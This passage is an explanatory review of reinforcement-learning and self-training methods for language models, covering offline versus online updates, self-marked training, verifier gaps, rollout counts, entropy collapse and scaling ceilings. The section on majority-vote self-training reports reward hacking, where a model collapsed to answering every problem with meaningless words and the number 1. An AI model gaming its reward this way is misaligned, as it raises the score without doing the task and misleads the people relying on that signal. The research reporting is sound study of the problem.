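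| Starting model | Before training | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | GRPO, round 1 | GRPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 52.3% | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 51.2% |

This only partly supports the claim that offline methods help mainly at the start. DPO's second round added almost nothing to any model. GRPO's second round added 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B, but it added little to two other models and lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder.

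The large difference for Qwen3-8B comes entirely from one test, which uses 500 problems from APPS. On the other five tests, DPO and GRPO both average 69.5% after two rounds. Qwen3-8B started at only 11.8% on the APPS problems, well below the three older models, which suggests that it had trouble with the required output format. GRPO's reward included small bonuses for expected text and small penalties for extra characters, and DPO's did not. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from better formatting.

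DPO's flat second round may also reflect a learning rate that was too low. Zhoubian and colleagues used 0.0000001 for every method. Oh and colleagues tested DPO on a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and on different tasks. Five times that rate barely improved their model (from 38.8% to 38.9%), while fifty times that rate brought it to 47.9%. Zhoubian and colleagues' experiment also changed the loss, the reward and the age of the attempts together, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

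ReST-GRPO, proposed by Zhoubian and colleagues, combines stored and fresh attempts. It samples 30 solutions to each problem, drops problems whose solutions all score about the same, and keeps the opening lines of the best remaining solutions. GRPO then trains the policy on the original problems and on these partial solutions, with the current policy generating the rest each time. Short openings are more likely to be chosen than long ones, which leaves more of the solution for the policy to generate.

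In a controlled run with Qwen3-8B, ReST-GRPO and ordinary GRPO used the same reward and number of updates. They took 405 and 410 processor-hours respectively, including the time spent on the stored solutions. ReST-GRPO scored 20.7% on the APPS selection and 44.0% on BigCodeBench, another programming test, while ordinary GRPO scored 18.0% and 41.6%. The stored solutions only determined where the model started writing, so they could be useful without the model having to imitate them.

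## When the model marks its own answers

Most of the experiments described so far used an answer key or program tests to mark attempts. Many problems have no such check, so the model has to mark its own attempts, either by judging each one or by taking a vote among its answers. Training can then level off because of the marking, no matter how fresh the attempts are or which update the trainer uses.

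### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a verifier can contribute to training. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained by keeping only the attempts that the verifier approves:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the accuracy of the model f, and f[w] is the same model's attempts after weighting. In the simplest case, an approved attempt has weight 1 and a rejected one has weight 0.

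Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, and 40 are correct. The verifier approves all 40, rejects 40 of the wrong attempts and misses the error in the other 20. Of the 60 approved attempts, 67% are correct, so the gap is 27 points. If the model learns to reproduce the approved attempts exactly, its accuracy rises from 40% to 67%. In the next round, every wrong attempt contains the error that the verifier misses. The verifier approves everything, the gap is zero, and improvement stops with a third of the answers still wrong.

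Real training copies the approved attempts only approximately. If the new model's accuracy is within ε of the accuracy of the approved attempts, a round changes accuracy by the gap, plus or minus ε. If the gap is zero, any change in accuracy comes from this copying error.

Changing the update rule would not help in the example, because GRPO and DPO get no training signal when every attempt passes, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning only trains the model on what it already writes. New attempts would contain the same undetected error.

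Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 attempts per problem from base models in several families. On GSM8K, the gap was about zero or negative for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. For the versions with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it was 1.8 to 4.1 points when the model justified each verdict before giving it. The gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger generator, because the generator's remaining errors were harder to detect.

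The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was close to zero, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact cannot check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, most models still had no useful gap. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, with an accuracy of 8.8% and a gap of 17 points.

### Saturation after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on solutions to GSM8K problems that the models had written and approved themselves. They tried both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO with an imitation term. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On MATH, saturation took four rounds. When the 7B model gave its verdict without reasoning, the gap closed after a single round.

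Measuring only accuracy would have made the results look better. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap because they also learned to put their answers in the required format.

For the 7B model, pass@k rose over the rounds at small k but fell at large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and converges on wrong ones. When they tested this by replacing the model's verdicts with true answers, pass@k no longer fell. It still fell when the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B marked the answers. Marking errors therefore seem to have caused the loss of variety here, although Zeng and colleagues saw some loss on MATH even with an answer key.

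### Self-marked training on logic puzzles

Repeated training also levels off when answers are marked against the true answers, so a plateau in self-marked training doesn't by itself show that the verifier is at fault. A better test changes only how the answers are marked. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a study led by Google researchers. In each puzzle, the task is to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A must be a knave, because a knight could not truthfully say so. The statement is therefore false, so B must be a knight. Software generates the puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder.

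The main model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, made 8 attempts at each training puzzle and judged each attempt 16 times. An attempt counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts (the usual threshold) were favourable, and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. The team discarded the other attempts and used DPO to train the model on pairs of right and wrong ones. Later rounds reused the same training puzzles. These had only two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

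| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 self-marked round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| 2 self-marked rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| 3 self-marked rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 1 round with true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| 1 self-marked round, then 1 with true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
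| 2 self-marked rounds, then 1 with true answers | 85.0% | 61.9% | 25.0% | 52.6% |

The self-marked rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Even the last two gains may be overstated, because the team tried four thresholds in every round and reported the best result in the table. Averaged over the four thresholds, accuracy was 39.6% after the first round, 42.2% after the second and 42.4% after the third.

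A second round on the same puzzles, with the same update rule, raised the model that had reached 40.7% to 43.3% with its own marks and to 53.2% with true answers. The difference of about 10 points comes from the marking. Adding another self-marked round before the one with true answers brought no further benefit.

Qi and colleagues also tested the verifier on 100 attempts, half of them correct. Before training, Gemma 3 4B approved 26 of the 50 correct attempts and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. About 55% of the approved attempts were therefore correct, a gap of 5 points over the 50% in the full set. After one round of training, it approved 31 correct attempts and 9 wrong ones, which widened the gap to almost 28 points. Learning to solve the puzzles apparently also made the model better at checking attempts, although the sample is small.

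The second round brought only a small gain despite this large gap, so the gap alone does not predict how much a round will add. One possible reason for the small gain is that the model still rejected 19 of the 50 correct attempts. In DPO, a correct attempt that the verifier rejects can become the worse half of a pair, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it.

Some of what the model learned carried over to larger puzzles. Over three self-marked rounds, accuracy rose by 18.6 points on puzzles with four or five people and by 9.4 points on those with six to eight. Using puzzles with four or five people in the second round raised average accuracy to 44.8%, only 1.5 points higher than repeating the small puzzles did. With true answers for these larger puzzles, average accuracy reached 53.3%.

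Pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% over the three self-marked rounds. Qi and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing solutions more likely. Unlike Song and colleagues' experiment, this one showed no sign of a loss at large k. However, pass@32 is a weak measure on these puzzles, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers. Averaged over the seven puzzle sizes, 32 random guesses would include the right answer about 60% of the time.

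### Feedback and revision

In another version, the model wrote a criticism of each rejected solution and then revised it, up to four times. When a revision turned a rejected solution into an approved one, the two formed a DPO pair. The table gives accuracy on all puzzle sizes after one round of training:

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own feedback and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
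| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

With feedback, the 12B model scored within a point of the result from training on true answers. Revision can also make correct solutions wrong, which may explain why the smallest model did not benefit. In a sample of 100 attempts by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close, especially on harder puzzles.

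The 12B result does not show that true answers are unnecessary. The true-answer round used no revisions, so the solutions differed as well as the marks. One round with true answers is also not an upper limit, since the 4B model gained another 6.7 points from a second round, which used larger puzzles. Qi and colleagues did not report further rounds for the 12B model.

### Offline training without answers

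The team also trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and other questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. One offline round of DPO using the model's own judgments of its answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 49.7% to 51.5% on the hardest MATH problems. Scores on two easier tests changed by less than half a percentage point, and accuracy on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles fell slightly.

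Qi and colleagues compared these scores with those of models trained by online methods, which need more compute. INTUITOR, which rewards a model for confidence in its own output, scored 75% on MATH-500. Absolute Zero, in which the model writes and solves its own problems and a program checks the answers, scored 74.4%. Qi and colleagues conclude that offline preference training performs about as well as the online methods.

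This is weak evidence about the choice between offline and online training, and Qi and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled. The online methods started from base models, whereas the offline run started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 73.5%. For Gemma 3 4B, results generally improved as the offline training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 preference pairs, but doubling it to 40,000 added little and lowered accuracy on two tests.

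### Learning to agree with itself

A model can also mark its answers by majority vote. The trainer samples several attempts at a problem, treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward for online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 new attempts per problem and took a new vote each time.

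At first the method worked about as well as training with true answers. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC roughly doubled at its peak. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with true answers on the same problems kept improving accuracy gradually. With the easier MATH problems, accuracy also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the set.

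The reward kept rising as accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered every problem with a few meaningless words and the number 1. All attempts then agreed, so each received the full reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without doing the task better.

Suppose 20 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 12 give the right one. The mean reward is 0.625, so each wrong attempt scores 0.375 above the mean and each right one 0.625 below it. The original version of GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29. The next vote then comes from a model that favours the wrong answer even more, so fresh attempts do not correct the error and online exploration cannot make up for a poor verifier.

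Labelling the problems offline made training more stable. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem and kept those answers as fixed labels, while the current model generated the attempts. Accuracy was similar to that of training with continually updated votes, and training did not collapse. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but they don't shift to match the model's answers as it trains.

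Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse, at least for three passes, and produced accuracy comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. The team could select these problems without an answer key by choosing those where the starting model's vote was most decisive.

The early gains warrant some caution because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves with random rewards. However, the collapse is not specific to this model, since Shafayat and colleagues also saw it when training Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO, while training on MATH remained stable.

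In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with other rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence. Their analysis shows that all these methods strengthen the starting model's preferences, which helps when its preferred answers are right and hurts when they are wrong. The timing of the collapse depended mostly on the starting model.

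Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a simple formula for this strengthening. If a problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three attempts, the expected push towards an answer with probability p is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Training raises p when it is above 0.5 and lowers it when it is below, so the model moves towards whichever answer it already prefers. Switching to GRPO changes only how fast this happens. However, this effect does not explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem.

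The number of problems seems to matter for that. In He and colleagues' experiments, training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding attributes this to parameters that the problems share. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the model settles on separate answers more slowly as N grows. A shared tendency, such as a preference for the number 1, draws on the signal from all the problems, and its growth rate does not depend on N. In a large set, it has time to take over before the separate answers settle. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

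N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem, δ is the size of the random bias that starts it, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Halving λ therefore roughly quadruples the number of problems the model can train on safely.

Simulations agreed with the formula. In a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

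### Training the verifier

If marking limits the gains, a trainer can try to improve the verifier as well as the solver. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate verifiers and better at correcting errors, while training them only to solve problems hardly improved error correction. By contrast, Gemma 3 4B's verdicts improved after it trained on puzzle solutions.

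An answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not where the error lies. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by giving the model a reference solution to compare with the attempt. Wu and Raghunathan then train the same model to produce that feedback without seeing the reference, and also reward it for correct verdicts. The method needs reference solutions only during training.

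In tests of the method, Qwen3-8B worked on mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts. The model wrote a solution and revised it in response to the verifier's criticism, for up to 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier, against 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained verifier brought accuracy to 5.5%. On science questions selected in the same way, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one.

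The results depended on how the verifier was trained. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and imitating stored feedback from the better-informed version did not help. Training the verifier on feedback it generated itself succeeded. Wu and Raghunathan explain that a verifier trained on someone else's feedback does not learn to continue from its own wording, so small deviations can disrupt it.

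They also used the verifier to train the solver. They started with a model on which online reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains. They then continued training with the verifier's criticisms and the model's revisions included in each attempt, while still rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the accuracy of the model's first solutions, before any feedback:

| Training | Solved in under 20% of 32 attempts | Never solved in 32 attempts |
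|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning until it levelled off | 36.7% | 10.7% |
| Further training with feedback | 47.7% | 14.7% |

Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain. Training with feedback therefore got past a plateau, and the improvement remained without the verifier. But both forms of training rewarded correct answers, so the result does not show that a model can get past such a plateau by marking its own answers.

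Much of the gain did not require a trained verifier either. Across both groups of problems combined, first-solution accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver criticized its own work, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The gap was larger after 20 rounds of feedback and revision, when accuracy reached 39.4% with self-criticism and 43.3% with the trained verifier.

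## How long online reinforcement learning keeps improving

Online training can stop improving a model even with fresh attempts and a reliable answer key, which remove two causes of a plateau. The performance of STILL-3's 7-billion-parameter model leveled off after several hundred steps, and Wu and Raghunathan deliberately started from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved. Testing the claim that exploration keeps improving a model therefore requires much longer runs, with more search per problem.

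### Training for thousands of steps

In 2025, a team at NVIDIA presented ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, each of which updated the model on a batch of its own attempts. The run took 16,000 hours of GPU time. The model made large gains and rivalled bigger models on some tests.

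Long runs easily become unstable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, describe how a second version, ProRLv2, stayed on course for 3,000 steps:

- A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how far the policy can drift. A fixed reference would eventually hold back progress too, so the team resets it from time to time.
- The clipping limits leave more room for raising a token's probability than for lowering it, which helps unlikely tokens to become more common.
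- The trainer filters out groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong.
- The software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. The trainer corrects for the difference but caps the correction.

ProRL's gains grew roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size required about doubling the total number of steps. Liu and colleagues judged that the model had plateaued by step 3,000.

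### From 16 rollouts to 512

The same group then tested whether too little search had caused the plateau. They continued training the 3,000-step model in two runs, using the same 64 processors. One run kept ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem, and the other, BroRL (for "broadened" exploration), used 512. The last three columns of the table give average test scores. Reasoning Gym is a collection of reasoning tasks that software can check.

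| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Attempts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Model at step 3,000) | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 14.1 million | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
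| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

BroRL's final mathematics score was 1.0 point higher than the score of the run with 16 rollouts, but BroRL had also trained for 40 more hours and generated almost twice as many attempts. The fairest comparison is at similar numbers of attempts, 10.4 million for the run with 16 rollouts and 11.2 million for BroRL with 512. In that comparison, BroRL scored 0.6 points higher in both mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on Reasoning Gym, and it took 36 fewer hours.

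These differences are small. Liu and colleagues compared the two models on more than 10,000 test problems after about 140 hours of training each. BroRL's accuracy was 0.33 percentage points higher, and a statistical test put the odds of a lead that large arising by chance at less than one in a million. The test accounts for variation between problems, but not for how much the result would change if the team repeated the training.

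It is also unclear how flat the original run was. After 535 more steps with 16 rollouts, all three scores were still slightly above their values at step 3,000. Even a model whose gains follow the logarithm of training time would have improved only a little over that stretch, because going from 3,000 to 3,535 steps is less than a quarter of a doubling.

Some of BroRL's advantage comes from using the hardware better. Generating many attempts at the same problem together raised throughput from 36.5 to 72.4 attempts per second. A group of 512 attempts is also less likely than a group of 16 to be all correct or all wrong, and the usable share of attempts rose from 41% to 62%.

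BroRL cut the number of problems per step from 512 to 128, but it increased the rollouts per problem so much that each batch was still eight times as large, and the team raised the learning rate to match. In separate experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches reliably raised the level at which performance flattened, even with the same number of rollouts per problem. BroRL's gain may therefore be partly due to batch size as well as to a wider search of each problem.

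### The mass-balance argument

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using more rollouts. It concerns a single point in a text where some possible next tokens are correct and the rest are wrong. The trainer samples N tokens, rewards the correct ones and penalizes the wrong ones. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, this also changes the probabilities of the tokens that weren't sampled. If the total reward for the sampled tokens is positive, the unsampled ones become less likely, including the correct ones.

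They call this a mass balance, after the bookkeeping that physicists use for matter moving between containers. For one small update, the total probability of the correct tokens changes by

ΔQ⁺ = (η/N) × [(R⁺ − S) Q⁻ K⁺ + (S − R⁻) Q⁺ K⁻ + S (Q⁺ U⁻ − Q⁻ U⁺)]

Here Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the total probabilities of the correct and wrong tokens, R⁺ and R⁻ are their rewards, and η is the learning rate. K⁺ and K⁻ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens, and U⁺ and U⁻ are the same sums for the unsampled tokens. S is the sum of the rewards of the sampled tokens, each multiplied by its token's probability.

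S lies between R⁻ and R⁺, so the first two terms cannot be negative. Only the last term, which comes from the unsampled tokens, can reduce the probability of a correct choice. A token with probability p contributes an average of p²(1 − p)^N to this term's sums, which shrinks as N grows. If p is 1%, the factor (1 − p)^N is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512. If p is 0.1%, the factor is still 60% with 512 samples.

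In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples caused some correct tokens to lose probability, but none did with very large samples of up to 51,200.

The argument fits real training only loosely. It treats each token as right or wrong, but the trainer checks only the final answer. It also assumes that the trainer samples the same position N times, but two attempts at a problem usually diverge within a few words, so even 512 attempts reach most of the later positions only once. The formula gives a plausible reason why small groups can lose correct solutions, but it cannot predict how many rollouts a reasoning model needs.

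### The settings in between

BroRL compared only 16 and 512 rollouts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need intermediate and higher values, such as 64, 256 and 1,024, to find where the returns diminish. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, covered that range with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They treated the total number of attempts as a budget:

total attempts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

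They then looked for the best way to divide it, trying between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem. Most experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

On problems that this model solved 30% to 60% of the time, small groups of rollouts improved results fastest but levelled off early, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. The best group size stopped rising at 512 rollouts, and even 2,048 brought no further benefit. A plateau with few rollouts can therefore result from the settings, as Liu and colleagues argue, but adding rollouts also stops helping eventually.

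On problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best group size levelled off earlier, and 512 rollouts gave a lower final accuracy, which is surprising because hard problems seem to need more search. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the training budget on problems that stay unsolved, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems the model can solve. More rollouts did help the model solve a wider range of hard problems at least once in four attempts, but beyond a point they lowered average accuracy.

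The size of the problem set mattered too. With 6,000 training problems, gains continued up to 512 rollouts, but with 500 problems, 256 rollouts worked best and 512 led to overfitting.

These experiments also showed interference between problems, where updates that helped with some problems made the model worse at others. As a result, some problems that the starting model had solved at least 30% of the time ended up with a success rate near zero. For the same number of attempts, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems. This benefit differs from finding rare solutions, since the model could already solve the problems it got worse at.

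These experiments don't show how much 512 rollouts can help a model whose performance has already leveled off, because they began with models that had plenty of room to improve. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts only between 8 and 32 and kept the total batch size fixed, their training curves hardly changed.

### Entropy collapse

A model can only explore if its attempts differ, and reinforcement learning tends to make them alike. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choice of the next token is:

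H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. During training with automatic rewards, entropy often falls to a very low level, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) terms entropy collapse. The same work links a more severe collapse to a poorer match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

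Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy and performance R:

R = b − a × e^H

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. For a single choice, e^H is the effective number of equally likely options, so it equals 2 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. It falls to 1 when the model is certain, so the formula gives a ceiling of b − a.

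Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. At an entropy of 0.69, performance is 40%, and the ceiling is 60%. When entropy falls to 0.1, performance is about 58%, so the model has made about 90% of its possible gain. On this view, training raises accuracy by using up the variety in the model's outputs, and accuracy stops improving when no variety is left.

*PEAR* (2025) summarizes the finding that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage. Successful attempts consist mostly of tokens the model already favoured, so rewarding them narrows its choices further. Ordinary clipping also narrows the model's choices, as the experiments with random rewards showed. With a clipping range of 20% either way, an update stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen from 0.01 to 0.012. ProRLv2's wider upper limit lets the probability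 of rare tokens rise further before clipping applies.

The lost variety matters because some of it occurs at important points. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in rarely explored solutions. It therefore adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, so training favours uncertain steps slightly more.

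Keeping entropy high does not always help. In the rollout experiments, Cheng and colleagues got the best results on easier problems by rewarding entropy and penalizing distance from the starting model. On hard problems, the same reward and penalty made training unstable, and accuracy was higher without them. STILL-3's developers had trouble finding a reward for variety that was neither too strong nor too weak.

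A fitted relation also cannot show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned the right answers will be more certain of them, so entropy would fall even if something else limited the gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the role of entropy more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of the model before training. Over many attempts, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original model. Lost entropy therefore explained only part of the loss in coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at least once.

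### Ceilings that depend on the training recipe

Khatri and colleagues fit their S-shaped curve to a run's progress to find out how far the run can go. Suppose a model starts at 20% accuracy, the ceiling A is 60% and the steepness B is 1. Accuracy reaches 40% at C_mid, the amount of computing that gives half the total gain. The next three doublings of computing add 6.7, 5.3 and 3.6 points. The gains shrink even though each doubling takes as much computing as all the training before it.

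They tested whether the S-shaped curve could predict the later part of a training run from the earlier part. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law, the curve researchers usually fit to the initial training of language models, gave an impossible ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same half. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%. Across three separate runs of a smaller experiment, the S-shaped curve's estimates of the ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points.

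The ceiling depended on details that have little to do with exploration. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced the mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model. Larger batches and a longer limit on attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also improved results.

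Other choices mainly affected speed. Two ways of running generation and training in parallel reached similar ceilings, but one got there much faster. The best setting let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the model generating the attempts. This agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that training can use attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

A change that matters greatly in a weak recipe may matter little in a strong one. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their complete recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Their initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts were hitting the length limit. A researcher who saw only that run might have mistaken a technical fault for the limit of reinforcement learning.

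The estimated ceiling applies to one model and one collection of problems. Khatri and colleagues measured it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. On outside tests, runs with small batches stopped improving early, even while their accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising.

### An S-curve or a straight line

Several studies from 2026 fit a straight line against the logarithm of computing instead:

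R = R_ref + slope × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the performance at some chosen amount of computing, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in computing then adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. The table compares the S-curve from the example above with the straight line that touches it at C_mid:

| Computing | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| C_mid | 40.0% | 40.0% |
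| 2 × C_mid | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 4 × C_mid | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| 8 × C_mid | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| 16 × C_mid | 57.6% | 67.7% |

Between half and twice C_mid, the straight line and the S-curve never differ by more than 0.3 points, far less than the noise in most tests. At eight times C_mid, they are 5 points apart, and the straight line has passed the S-curve's ceiling. A run that covers only the middle of the curve therefore gives almost no information about whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

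In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where software can check every move. They described the improvement with a straight line because most of their runs ended well before any levelling off. Models that had seen more games before reinforcement learning improved faster, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. How long a run keeps improving therefore depends partly on what the model learned beforehand.

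In their study of how reinforcement learning changes reasoning, Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average scores better. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

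Whether improvement appears to level off also depends on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents, which were not language models, to play two video games and rated them with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The best Elo score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held when they used it to predict larger runs. Unlike accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, Elo has no upper limit. A straight line in Elo corresponds to an S-shaped curve in the chance of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress can look steady in Elo but level off when measured by win rate.

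The ceiling for one run is also a poor guide to the ceiling for the next generation of models. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a much higher ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter one. Shen and colleagues found that the better a model predicted human chess moves before reinforcement learning, the better it solved puzzles afterwards.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

If accuracy keeps rising, the model may be finding solutions it could not produce before, or it may be more often producing solutions it could already find. The second kind of progress must end once the model always solves the problems it used to solve only sometimes.

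Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. They tested base models and their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images, giving each model up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

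In one reinforcement learning run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve almost all the problems that a trained model could solve. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did better than the original at every number of attempts.

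The original models may have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models solved in under 5% of attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems solved by the original model and four of six solved by the trained one. The original models also caught up on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck.

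Yue and colleagues also report that the original model assigns a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. They mostly tested existing models and did not run training for thousands of steps. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 slightly improved the results over many attempts, and they leave open whether a model from a much larger training run would overtake the original.

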